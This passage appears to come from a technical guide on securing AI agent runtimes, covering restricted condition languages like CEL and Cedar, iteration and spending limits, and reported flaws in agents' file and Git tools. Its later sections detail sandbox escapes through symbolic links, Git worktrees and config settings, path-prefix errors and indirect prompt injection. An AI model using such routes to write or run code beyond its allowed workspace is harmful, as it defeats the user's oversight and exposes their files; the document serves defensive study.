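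The simplest defence is to leave out the power operator, since conditions rarely need it. Otherwise, the interpreter should limit the size of both operands before calculating a power. Multiplication also needs a type check, because in Python `"a" * 1000000000` builds a string of a billion characters.

Regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, can take just as much computation. Many engines use backtracking: they try one way of matching and, if it fails, return to the last choice and try another. The pattern `^(a+)+$` matches text made up of one or more groups of one or more letters "a". If the text is *n* letters "a" followed by a "b", no match exists, but a simple backtracking engine tries all 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways of dividing the letters into groups before it stops. For 30 letters, that is about 537 million ways. Even if the workflow's author wrote the pattern in good faith, a supplier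 can cause this delay by providing such a text.

Regular expression engines such as Google's RE2 avoid backtracking by following all possible matches at once, so their running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. They don't support some pattern features that depend on backtracking.

### CEL

Google created CEL for use inside other programs. Debian's *langdef.md*, a packaged copy of the language definition, lists "execution of untrusted expressions with reliable containment" as one of CEL's main applications. An expression can only compute a result from its inputs. The grammar has no assignments, function definitions or general loops, so every expression terminates. An expression can use only the variables and functions that the application provides, and Google's Go package has the developer declare these before compiling any expression.

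CEL's design also limits the resource use described above. It has no power operator. Its integers have 64 bits, and a result that doesn't fit causes an error. Regular expressions follow RE2's syntax, and the language definition requires match time to be at most proportional to the product of the input sizes, a limit that an engine with exponential backtracking would exceed.

The language still has a small set of macros that go through a list, such as `all`, which tests a condition on every element, and `map`, which transforms every element. The definition gives bounds on the computation that different parts of the language require. In these bounds, *P* is the size of the expression without its literals, *B* is the size of the variables' values, and *I* is *B* plus the size of the literals.

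| Part of the language | Documented bound |
|---|---|
| Ordinary operators and literals | Time and space *O*(*P* × *I*) |
| Text searches such as `contains` and `matches` | Time *O*(*B*² × *P*) |
| Repeated joining of strings or lists with `+` | Time and space *O*(*B* × *P*²) |
| Nested or chained macros | Exponential in the size of the expression |

Once an application enables CEL's macros, an expression is still guaranteed to terminate, but it can run for a very long time. The claim on Google's project page that CEL "evaluates in linear time" no longer holds. If an author nests `all` 30 levels deep over a list of two elements, the innermost test runs 2³⁰ times, or about a billion, in an expression of only about 400 characters. With a list of 1,000 elements, three levels are enough to reach a billion.

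The definition allows applications to limit the nesting of macros or turn macros off, and the example condition doesn't need any. A developer who keeps macros should also limit the length of the lists. The application is also responsible for the computing resources that extension functions use, and has to make sure that they have no side effects an expression can observe.

### Cedar

Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a narrower purpose. It decides whether a user or program may perform an action. An application supplies a set of policies, and each one permits or forbids certain requests. The example could look like this:

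```
permit (principal, action == Action::"book", resource)
when {
    context.score.greaterThanOrEqual(decimal("0.8")) &&
    context.status == "approved"
};
```

In Cedar, `principal` is whoever makes the request, `resource` is what the request concerns, and `context` holds other data. Cedar's basic numbers are integers, so decimals need their own comparison functions.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language with no side effects and no general loops. Most operators take constant time, and the looping constructs take linear time. Cedar can test whether a set contains certain values, but it has no counterpart to CEL's `map`, which runs an author-supplied expression on each element, so it avoids the exponential case. Cedar sets no maximum policy size, so an author can still submit an extremely long policy. The project's security page advises applications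 to impose a limit.

The team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and that a policy that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. They also proved that a policy accepted by Cedar's validator will not cause certain kinds of error, such as a type mismatch, if the data match the declared format. Applications run a separate Rust version, which the proofs don't cover directly, so the team runs it and the Lean model on the same random inputs and compares the results. This testing had found nearly two dozen bugs by the time of the paper.

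Restricting the language also lets a program check whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests and, if they don't, produce a request on which they differ. Cutler and colleagues report an average of 75.1 milliseconds to translate and solve such questions for their example policies. A developer could use this check to confirm that a simplified condition doesn't allow more requests than the original. The drawback is that Cedar only answers "allow" or "deny". That is enough to decide whether a tool call may go ahead, but CEL can also return a number or a string for choosing between several branches.

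### Missing values and failing closed

Evaluation can end in true, false or an error, and the runtime needs a rule for handling errors. Treating an error as false can be unsafe. In the original invoice workflow, `total > 1000` sends an invoice to a manager. If the total is missing and the runtime treats the error as false, the agent books the invoice without review. Failing closed means taking the least harmful outcome, which here is to stop or ask a person.

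The runtime also has to preserve a missing-value error until it has evaluated the whole expression. If a missing `status` makes `status == "rejected"` false, then `not (status == "rejected")` is true, and the workflow continues even though it never received a status. The interpreter above avoids this by rejecting the entire condition. It also rejects results other than true or false, because Python treats any non-empty string as true, including `"false"`.

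The special value NaN ("not a number") causes a similar problem. Python's JSON reader accepts it by default, so a tool result can contain it. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so if `score` is NaN, `score >= 0.8` is false but `not (score < 0.8)`, which looks equivalent, is true. The runtime should reject NaN before it evaluates any condition.

CEL returns an error for an unknown variable or a missing map key, and a condition can test for a key with `has()`. But if a declared number is missing from a message in protocol buffers, Google's format for structured data, CEL may read it as zero, so `total > 1000` is false without an error. In version 3 of the format, `has()` can't distinguish an ordinary number that is missing from one that is zero. The application has to check for required fields itself.

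CEL's `&&` and `||` ignore an error on one side when the other side determines the result. For example, `||` returns true if one side is true and the other is an error, in either order. This is logically sound because the failed side couldn't have changed the result, but it can hide a broken condition for a long time. One Cloud Please, a cloud computing blog, warns of a similar effect in Cedar, which doesn't evaluate the second half of an expression when the first half determines the result.

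Cedar has no null value, and its validator requires a policy to check that an optional attribute exists before using it. According to Cedar's authorization documentation, the engine skips a policy that produces an error, so an error doesn't necessarily lead to a denial. For example, one policy might permit the agent to book invoices while another forbids it when the total is above 1,000. If the total is missing, the second policy produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the first one allows the booking. The designers chose this rule so that one faulty policy couldn't make an application with a hundred working ones deny every request. Cedar does return a list of the errors, so an agent runtime that needs to fail closed can refuse whenever the list isn't empty.

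Errors can also disappear while someone is editing a workflow. Desai (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explains that the workflow editor in Microsoft Foundry silently resets an invalid If/Else condition to its default. The workflow's author may then believe a rule is in force when the editor has discarded it.

### Evaluate once

A restricted language limits what an expression can do, but it doesn't stop a supplier's text from changing the expression. Suppose the runtime builds the condition by pasting that text between the quotation marks in `status == "..."`. The supplier can include a quotation mark to end the string early, then add another condition. In CEL or Cedar, the added condition still can't read a file, but it can make the whole expression true, which may be enough for a dishonest supplier.

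The solution is to keep the condition separate from the data. The runtime parses the text that the workflow's author wrote, and afterwards supplies `status` as a value. The parse tree depends only on the author's text, and a quotation mark in the data is just another character to compare. Cedar's security page likewise calls building policies by joining strings "error-prone and insecure" and recommends templates, which have slots for values.

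A runtime can break this rule without joining any strings deliberately. Cohen and Fogel describe a form in the workflow product n8n where one page asks for a name and the next page thanks the visitor by name:

1. The first pass replaces the name's placeholder with whatever the visitor typed, and treats it as ordinary text.
2. The second pass searches the finished page for expression markers and evaluates anything it finds between them.

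If the visitor typed an expression with its markers, the second pass runs it. A reviewer who reads either pass alone will see nothing wrong. Even a perfect sandbox would let the visitor's expression read the workflow's data. n8n fixed the problem by deleting the second pass. This removed no features, because the first pass had already resolved every expression the form's author intended.

The runtime must never use the output of one evaluation, including text from the model, as the source text of another. If the model needs to write conditions, the runtime should parse them with the restricted language's parser.

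### What agent builders use

Several current products use CEL. Agno's *CEL Expressions* describes it as an alternative to Python functions for evaluating conditions, ending loops and choosing a route. The reason it gives is that a workflow editor can change the expressions as text and a database can store them. In Inworld's *Common Expression Language*, expressions such as `input.confidence > 0.8` determine which connection in a graph the runtime follows. OpenAI's *Node reference* specifies CEL for the If/else and While steps of Agent Builder, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026.

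AWS offers an even smaller language in Bedrock Flows, its visual workflow builder. According to AWS's guide, conditions use relational and logical operators to compare an input with another input or a constant. *FlowCondition* limits each condition to 64 characters, of which the example would use 37, and *ConditionFlowNodeConfiguration* allows at most five conditions per step. These limits rule out most expressions that would need a lot of computation before evaluation starts. AWS uses Cedar for permissions in its agent platform, AgentCore, as *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains.

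Microsoft uses Power Fx, a formula language similar to Excel's, for IF conditions, according to its Foundry blog. Microsoft's *Declarative Workflows* describes a "PowerFx-like expression language" for the company's Agent Framework, where a workflow can read some variables but not change them. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 of these workflows for Python and .NET in July, describing them as "orchestration as data rather than code".

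Salesforce and IBM each have their own format for conditions. Conditions in Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* combine comparisons using `and`, `or` and parentheses, and the reference's first example explicitly checks for a missing value. IBM's *Decisions node* uses a table of rules in which the first matching row determines the result.

These documents show which language an author writes conditions in, but a product could still translate a small language into Python or JavaScript and run it there. A developer choosing between products should therefore ask how each evaluator works. Not every product uses a restricted language. According to Cohen and Fogel, n8n was still running expressions as JavaScript behind a syntax-tree filter in March 2026.

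## What a limit on iterations can and cannot guarantee

In the invoice workflow, the runtime asks the model for another draft whenever the checking program rejects one. No program can determine in advance whether every such loop will end, so runtimes set a limit on iterations. A limit can guarantee that the loop stops, but not that the agent has finished its work or that the cost stays low.

### Why no general test exists

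Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. A common version of the argument assumes that such a test exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose `halts(program, input)` always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program called `contrary`, which takes the text of any program, asks `halts` what that program does when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If the answer is "it halts", `contrary` loops forever. Otherwise it stops.
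3. Run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` answers that it will stop, it loops forever. If `halts` answers that it will loop, it stops.

The test is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

A halting test can still work for many programs if it may answer "unknown" for others. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, scored close to the best specialised tools. They were much weaker at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly identified a program that might never stop, its proof passed an automatic checker only 41% of the time.

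The code of an agent loop may be only a few lines that tell it to continue while the model's reply contains a tool call. When the loop ends depends on what the model writes after reading tool results that don't exist until the loop runs, so the code alone doesn't determine it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies agent loops by what decides whether they continue: a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, the state of an outside system, or a mixture of these.

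*SoK* (2025), a paper on trust and authorization in agents, argues that an agent with memory and recursive tool use can carry out any computation, so predicting where it ends up is equivalent to the halting problem. It concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. That conclusion is too strong for resource use, because a limit on iterations sets a worst case whatever the agent does.

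### What each kind of limit bounds

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) proves that a limit works for a loop in which one model writes drafts and another criticises them. The counter rises by exactly one per round, and the loop stops when the counter reaches the maximum. No setting can switch that check off, so the loop ends whatever the models write.

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) proves a similar theorem for agent loops in general, with the proof checked in the proof assistant Coq. The theorem assumes that every model call and tool call eventually returns. A limit of 25 steps can't end a loop that is stuck waiting on its third step, so each call also needs a timeout. If each step makes one model call and one tool call, and the runtime ends each call after 60 seconds, then 25 steps take at most about 50 minutes.

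| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or turns | Rounds of the agent loop | The cost and duration of each round |
| Retries | Attempts at one failing operation | The number of operations that fail |
| Nesting depth | Levels of agents that start other agents | The number of agents at each level |
| Wall-clock time | How long the task may run | How much it spends in that time |
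| Tokens | Text that models read and write | Tool calls that involve no model |
| Money | Charges at known prices | Harm that costs nothing, such as a deleted file |

A depth limit can still allow a lot of work. If each agent may start five helpers and the limit is three levels of helpers, a task can involve 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With 25 turns each, they can take 3,900 turns in total.

A time limit works only if the runtime stops the work when time runs out. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) lists design decisions for agent runtimes and tests many of them on Crewroom, Joshi's own product. In one test, Crewroom reported that a command had exceeded its three-second timeout, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held up the agent for 45 seconds. To enforce a timeout, the runtime has to kill the command's process and any processes it has started.

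If the runtime checks a spending limit after each model reply, the last reply can exceed the limit, and several parallel calls can exceed it by more. If the runtime treats an unknown price as zero, the agent can spend without limit, so Joshi recommends that the runtime not start a run with a spending limit when the price is unknown.

### Effective bounds

A program with an iteration limit can still run forever if the limit doesn't cover the whole repeated path, or if the model or a tool result can remove it.

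Suppose the agent that drafts an invoice entry is limited to 25 turns per run, and the checking program sends every faulty entry back to it. The limit stops each run, but the checker can keep starting new ones. Hou and colleagues give this as a typical case of a limit in the wrong place. They also don't count an exit as a bound if it depends on the model's output, such as a loop that ends when the model writes "done". Joshi describes a less visible mistake, in which one branch of the code returns to the start of the loop without increasing the counter.

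Timeouts can fail in a similar way. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a program restart its timeout clock when the other side reports progress, which is sensible for a slow tool. But a faulty or hostile tool could report progress forever, so the specification also recommends a maximum timeout that applies regardless of progress.

An effective bound needs a quantity that falls on every trip round the loop and that nothing in the loop can raise. The simplest way to arrange this is to create one allowance for the whole task and charge every model call and every tool try to it:

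```
task = {calls: 60, tokens: 400000, deadline: now + 10 minutes}  # set once

function charged(action, most_tokens):
    if task.calls < 1 or task.tokens < most_tokens
                      or now >= task.deadline:
        end the task with the reason "limit reached"
    task.calls  = task.calls - 1
    task.tokens = task.tokens - most_tokens     # reserve the worst case
    result, used = run(action), killing it at task.deadline
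    if used is known:
        task.tokens = task.tokens + most_tokens - used
    return result
```

The number of remaining calls only falls, so the task makes at most 60 calls, no matter how the loops are nested. The runtime can calculate `most_tokens` before a model call by counting the input tokens and adding the maximum output it will allow. If calls run in parallel, the check and the two subtractions have to be one atomic operation. Otherwise, two calls can both pass the check when the remaining allowance covers only one.

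### Nested limits multiply

Without a shared allowance, limits at different levels multiply. Suppose the workflow allows 10 attempts at an invoice, each attempt is an agent run of up to 25 turns, and the runtime tries each tool call up to 3 times. If each turn makes one tool call, the workflow can make

10 × 25 × 3 = 750 tries.

Each of the three numbers looks small, and three different people may have chosen them. The total also depends on what the last setting counts. If it means three *retries* after a first failure, each call can run four times and the total is 1,000.

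Joshi found that the part of Crewroom that sends requests to the model tried three times, and the loop around it could repeat that for six rounds, making up to 18 requests. A separate limit on the number of rounds capped the total, but the screen showed the wrong limit. During a simulated overload, Crewroom stopped retrying after about 260 seconds, although the screen showed that it would keep trying for ten minutes.

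Engineers know the same effect from chains of web services. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, consider *d* services in a row, each of which retries a failed request up to *n* times. If each request fails with probability *p*, the load on the last service grows by a factor of at most

(1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ)ᵈ.

The bound on the load increase is a factor of about 6.6 for three services, three retries and a failure rate of one half. In simulations of a five-service chain, the load rose by a factor of 1.18 to 1.34, well below the bound, mainly because overloaded services turned requests away.

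An agent can come much closer to the worst case. If it asks for a file that doesn't exist, every try fails, so *p* is 1 and the formula gives 4³ = 64 for the same three levels. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of an agent that uses tools, lists missing files among the errors where retrying uses up the budget without giving the model new evidence. A runtime should therefore retry only errors that may go away, such as a dropped connection, and only at one level.

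### Why a retry must not renew the allowance

A limit of 25 turns doesn't limit the total if the runtime restarts the agent with another 25 whenever it fails and nothing limits the number of failures. An attacker who can cause an error, for example with a document that the parser can't read, can get as many turns as they like.

An agent's step limit can also be renewed without an obvious retry. Some runtimes end the agent's turn while a long command runs in the background, then start a new turn when the command finishes. If each new turn comes with a full set of steps, an agent that starts another background command every turn can continue indefinitely. The same can happen when an agent hands its task to a new helper that has its own limit.

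A retry should therefore draw on what remains of the original allowance. The drawback is that an agent that fails near the end may have too little left to recover. The runtime can keep a reserve for this, as long as the reserve is part of the original total and nothing refills it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds its token ledger around such a reserve. A person may still grant more, but that should be a new decision about a stated amount.

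### Why a step limit is a loose limit on cost

Language models don't remember earlier calls, so the runtime normally sends the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose the starting prompt has 2,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and each step adds 1,000 tokens of model output and tool results. Step *k* then reads 2,000 + 1,000(*k* − 1) tokens, and *n* steps together read

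2000*n* + 1000*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

| Steps | Input at the last step | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26,000 | 350,000 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 |

When a run has four times as many steps, the model reads almost fifteen times as many tokens. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for conversations in general.

Runs with the same number of steps can use very different numbers of input tokens. If a tool returns an extra 50,000 tokens at step 2 of a 25-step run, the model reads them again in each of the 23 remaining steps. This adds 1,150,000 input tokens, more than three times the original total, without increasing the step count.

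Liu also proved that a run costs at most the number of steps multiplied by the price of the most expensive call. The paper's example gives a maximum of 20 cents for 20 steps at one cent each, which is correct only if no call costs more than one cent. In the calculation above, the last of the 25 steps processes 13 times as much text as the first. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the amount of text still grows.

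A runtime can slow this growth by limiting the size of tool results and summarising old parts of the conversation. If it keeps the input to each step below 10,000 tokens, 100 steps use at most a million input tokens. But summaries can make the agent repeat itself. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that require many tool calls. The model repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of runs with the full history and 57.3% with summaries. A developer who shortens the history to save tokens should therefore also limit total tokens.

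### Stuck agents and long tasks

The main problem with all these limits is that a step count doesn't distinguish a stuck agent from one doing a long but legitimate task. An agent that books 400 invoices in three steps each takes 1,200 steps and finishes its work. An agent that can't find one missing tax number can also take 1,200 steps. A limit low enough to stop the stuck agent early would also interrupt the useful one, and raising the limit lets the stuck agent waste more steps.

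Many runtimes therefore look for signs that an agent is stuck. They usually record a fingerprint of each tool call, computed from the tool's name and arguments, and count repeats. OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), keeps the last 20 fingerprints. When one appears three times, OpenDev skips the call and warns the model. If the model makes the same call again, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to allow it.

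A check for repeated calls can miss a stuck agent. The runtime in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures, but any change in the arguments resets the count. An agent that adds another space to its search query each time would never trigger either response.

The check can also stop an agent that is doing well. An agent waiting for a build to finish may have good reason to ask for its status ten times and get the same answer nine times. In the experiments by Chen, Singh and colleagues, an average of 59.5% of runs with a repeated call and result failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Repetition is a warning sign, but about 40% of the runs that contained it succeeded, and a rule that ended every run at the first repeat would have stopped those too. Harder tasks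 may also explain part of the difference in failure rates, since they could cause both repetition and failure.

Blocking a repeated call doesn't necessarily change what the model does next. When the researchers refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block. The block avoids running the tool again, but the model still has to generate a reply. Warnings worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing DNA sequencing data. They ended the repetition in 12 of 14 cases, and in the other two it continued until the agent reached the limit on calls.

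A loop can also stop when the work stops changing. Shrivastava compared the meaning of successive drafts numerically and stopped after two small changes in a row. On 60 test questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than a fixed six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But a fixed limit of three rounds used 53% fewer, also with no detectable loss, so most of the waste in this test came from setting the limit too high. Adding a model to judge the quality of every draft more than doubled the token use.

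No refinement can make checks for repetition fully reliable. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result on the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what a program does, including whether it is making progress. Checks for repetition can still stop many stuck agents early, and a fixed limit stops the rest.

When work comes in separate items, such as invoices, the runtime can give each item its own small allowance of steps. An agent stuck on one invoice then stops quickly, while a batch of 400 still gets enough steps. The runtime has to supply the list of invoices, because an agent that can add items can also increase its total allowance. The runtime should also confirm each booking in the accounts system instead of relying on the model's statement that it has finished. A total limit is still necessary, since a supplier could send 10,000 invoices.

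### What should happen at the limit

When an agent reaches its limit, the runtime can return an error, return a partial result or ask a person. An error is the safest default when another program will use the result. The most dangerous choice is to return the latest draft as if it were finished. In the invoice workflow, the checking program has just rejected that draft, and the next step might book it.

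A partial result is useful if the user can see that it is partial. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent report what it accomplished and why it stopped, suggest what the user could do, and save its state so that the task can resume. The runtime should write the reason for stopping, since the runtime applied the limit and a model's explanation might be a guess. Under Joshi's rule, every run ends with exactly one recorded reason, which the user sees whenever the run didn't finish normally.

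Asking a person is the best way to tell a long task from a stuck one, if somebody is there to answer. The question should include what the agent has done and spent so far. If nobody answers within a set time, the runtime should stop.

Stopping an agent at its iteration limit does not undo what it has already done. If it has booked 30 of 50 invoices, those 30 remain booked, and any emails it has sent stay sent. The runtime needs a record of completed actions so that a later run can continue with the 31st invoice.

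The hardest case is an action with an unknown outcome. Suppose the agent asks the accounts system to book an invoice, and the deadline passes before the reply arrives. The system may or may not have made the booking, and a retry could pay the supplier twice. Joshi's remedy is to log each action with side effects before it starts. If the log shows no result, the next run must treat the outcome as unknown and check before repeating the action. Chen, Lyu and colleagues likewise forbid a retry until the runtime has established from the outside system whether the action took place. The accounts system can also accept each invoice number only once, which makes a repeated booking request harmless.

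## Reported flaws in agents' file and Git tools

Public vulnerability records describe path checks that failed in products already in use. Many of the flaws recorded in 2025 and 2026 are predictable from how paths work, such as comparing strings instead of path components. Others arose when two tools or processes each stayed within their own limits but together exceeded them.

### Two ways out of the reference file server

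Anthropic maintains the Filesystem MCP server as a reference implementation, which other developers can use as a model. The user lists the allowed directories at start-up, and the server should refuse any path outside them. In March 2025, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found two ways around this restriction.

CVE-2025-53110 is the string-prefix error. If `/srv/invoices` was allowed, an agent could also list, read and write files in `/srv/invoices-private`. The flaw exposed only directories whose paths began with the text of an allowed path.

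CVE-2025-53109 exposed every file that the server process had permission to open. The server did check symbolic links, but it handled errors badly:

1. It asked the operating system for the canonical path of the requested file.
2. If that path was outside the allowed directories, the code raised an error.
3. An error handler, written for files that don't exist yet, caught every error from steps 1 and 2. It checked the directory that contained the requested name and, if that directory was allowed, approved the original path.

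When a link pointed outside the allowed directories, step 2 correctly raised an error. Step 3 then treated the error as meaning that the file was new, found that the link itself was in an allowed directory, and approved the request. Beber used the flaw to read a protected system file and to run code by writing to a location from which macOS starts programs at login.

The handler should have caught only "not found" errors. It also needed a test for broken links, which produce the same error.

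After the server opened a directory for Claude during the tests, Claude compared the directory with the server's list of allowed directories and wrote that the mismatch might be a security vulnerability. Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.7.1, released on July 1, 2025, three months after Beber reported them.

### The same mistakes elsewhere

Beber also found the prefix error in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was supposed to stay within its current working directory. To exploit it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an attacker needed a neighbouring directory with the same prefix and a way to get untrusted text into the model's input. Version 0.2.111 fixed the error.

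A year after Beber's report, the code editor Cursor had nearly the same fault as the Filesystem server's link check, in that a fallback cancelled a correct check. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) describes how Cursor's agent canonicalised a path before writing, but fell back to the original path if canonicalisation failed. An agent acting for an attacker could cause that failure by using a link whose target didn't exist or by removing read permission from the path. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.

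Version 0.5.8 of filesystem-mcp, a third-party MCP file server by sylphxltd, checked paths before resolving the links in them (CVE-2025-67366). The NVD entry, published in January 2026, lists no fixed version.

Liran Tal's *A Directory Traversal Vulnerability I found in Mastra AI Frameworks MCP Server*, published by Node.js Security, describes a flaw in the documentation server for Mastra, a framework for building agents. The server was meant to read only its own documentation folder. When a path led outside that folder, the reading function logged a traversal attempt but returned "not found", as it did for a misspelt file name. The calling function then used the rejected path to search for similar documents nearby. An agent could therefore list directories in the user's home folder, although the flaw revealed only names, not file contents.

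Tal recommends stopping as soon as the reading function fails, and checking the path again inside the search function. Tal's code for stopping would also remove the suggestions for spelling mistakes, but returning separate results for "refused" and "not found" would keep those suggestions. The Mastra check that Tal quotes also contains the string-prefix error. The flaw affects versions up to 0.13.18.

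The program knowns gives agents access to a project's files. Before version 0.30.0, it did not validate the paths in tool arguments at all, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-86439* (2026), a September entry from Croatia's national computer security team. Anyone who could supply those arguments could read, create, overwrite and delete Markdown files outside the project. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-86541* (2026), also from September, describes a worse flaw in the program's code-replacement function, which could overwrite any file, including the scripts that a shell runs when it starts.

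### A file written now, a command run later

Ansible Lightspeed is the AI assistant for Ansible, Red Hat's tool for configuring computers automatically. Its MCP server comes with an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44192*, a path error in the server let an attacker use indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the agent read, to write files to any directory the user could write to.

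The harm could come much later, if the user built an execution environment (the packaged system in which Ansible runs its tasks). The build could then expose files from the user's machine or run the attacker's commands. A person watching the agent would have seen it only save a file. Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate and lists no fixed version and no workaround that meets its standards.

### Why the Git server needed several checks

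Git records successive versions of the files in a directory, called a repository. To record a change, a user stages the file, which copies its contents into Git's database, and then commits it. A diff lists the changes between two versions.

Anthropic's Git MCP server has an option that should restrict the agent to one repository. The security company Cyata reports in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* that the server never compared this setting with the repository named in a tool call, so an agent could use any repository on the machine (CVE-2025-68145).

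The `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, also had no restriction on where it could do so, and could turn a directory of private keys into a repository. MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-68143, says the maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 because the server only needed to work on existing repositories.

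CVE-2026-27735 affected a legitimate repository. The `git_add` tool used the GitPython library, which didn't check that files were inside the repository. Huang and colleagues found that the tool could therefore copy an outside file into Git's database if given a path containing "..". The next diff showed the file's contents to the model, and if somebody committed the file and uploaded the repository, the contents could reach another computer.

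These attacks take several calls, and each call needs a different check:

| Call | Effect | Check before the call runs |
|---|---|---|
| `git_init` | Turns a directory into a repository | The directory is inside the workspace |
| `git_add` | Copies files into Git's database | Every file is inside the repository |
| `git_diff_staged` | Returns the staged changes | The repository is one the user allowed |

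Both `git_init` and `git_add` need a path check. If only `git_add` has one, an agent can create a repository among the private keys and then stage them, because they are inside that repository. A check only in `git_init` still lets the agent stage a file from outside a legitimate repository. Checking for outside files at the diff would be too late, because that call names only the repository and Git reads the contents from its database, so there is no outside path to examine.

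Huang and colleagues planted a credential file and replayed the staging and diff calls on the old version of the server, which returned the file's contents. When they repeated the calls inside an operating-system sandbox, staging the credential file failed with a permission error, but staging an ordinary file inside the repository still worked.

To fix `git_add`, the maintainers replaced the library function with a call to the Git command line, which refuses files outside the repository. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) gives 2026.1.14 as the first safe version. Version 2025.12.18, which Cyata advised users to install, therefore still had this flaw.

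Cyata found that the `git_diff` tool passed its target, normally a branch or commit name, to Git without checking it (CVE-2025-68144). Git treats text that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one option writes the diff to a file. A tool meant only to read could therefore overwrite any file the server could write. Putting `--` before a list of file names tells Git that no more options follow. Branch and commit names come before that marker, so the tool should reject any that begin with a hyphen.

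Cyata also ran code by combining `git_init` with a separate tool for writing files. A repository's settings can name commands for Git to run when it stages a file, so anyone who can write those settings can run commands. The attack did not require a path flaw in the file tool, because the new repository could be in a directory where the tool was allowed to write. Cyata advises users to review which servers they run together. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws in seven coding agents that let a repository received from someone else run commands through similar settings. Four had no patch when the article appeared in September.

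### Boundaries in coding agents

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, runs commands in a sandbox that should allow writing only in the folder where the user started the session. When the model chose a working directory for a command, however, Codex used that directory as the sandbox's writable root. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) reports that this allowed the agent to write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission. The flaw did not affect the separate block on network access. Since version 0.39.0, Codex has used the canonicalised path of the user's starting folder to set the boundary.

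Claude Code has had several path flaws since the prefix error. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* records a link-following flaw that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.120. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes another in the deny rules, where users list files the agent must not open. If the agent could reach a link to a denied file, it could read the file through that link. Version 2.1.7 fixed this flaw. A deny rule has to apply to the file that a path leads to, since one file can have any number of links.

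Shell commands are harder to check than a file tool's arguments because the runtime has to work out from a command's text which files the command will write. The runtime's parser may also interpret that text differently from the shell. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) reports that Claude Code incorrectly parsed one of the ways to send output to a file in zsh, the default shell on macOS. As a result, a command could write outside the working directory without a prompt asking the user for permission.

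The `cd` command changes the directory from which the shell resolves later relative paths, so after a `cd` into a protected folder, a harmless-looking name such as `settings.json` can refer to a protected file. OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026) reports that Claude Code did not properly check a change of directory followed by a write to a protected folder.

A sandbox avoids this guesswork, because the operating system checks the files that a command actually opens. It doesn't help if a program outside the sandbox trusts what the command leaves behind. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes such a case in Claude Code:

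1. A command inside the sandbox created a symbolic link in the workspace that pointed outside it. The sandbox permitted this, because creating a link changes nothing at its target.
2. Claude Code's main process, which ran outside the sandbox, later wrote to a path that went through the link.
3. The operating system followed the link, and the main process wrote outside the workspace without asking the user.

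Neither the command nor the main process could have done this alone. Version 2.1.64 fixed the flaw. In general, a process with wider permissions has to treat every path in the workspace as untrusted, even if the model never names an outside file.

Git worktrees caused another sandbox escape in mid-2026. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to a repository. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), Claude Code allowed a worktree named `.git`, the name Git reserves for a repository's own data, and could move to worktrees outside the sandbox. Together with symbolic links, this let a malicious repository overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the sandbox. Anthropic introduced the flaw in version 2.1.38 and fixed it in 2.1.163.

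Claude Code's `/copy` command had a flaw that did not involve the model. It saved the latest reply under a fixed name in the computer's shared temporary folder. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), any other user of the machine could read the reply, or plant a link at that path in advance to redirect the write. Programs normally avoid this by creating a private file with an unpredictable name.

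### Approval prompts that name the wrong file

Many coding agents ask the user before changing a file. In July 2026, the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, a test of six assistants on a repository where a file that looked like a settings file was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere. *GhostApproval* reports flaws in how all six followed links.

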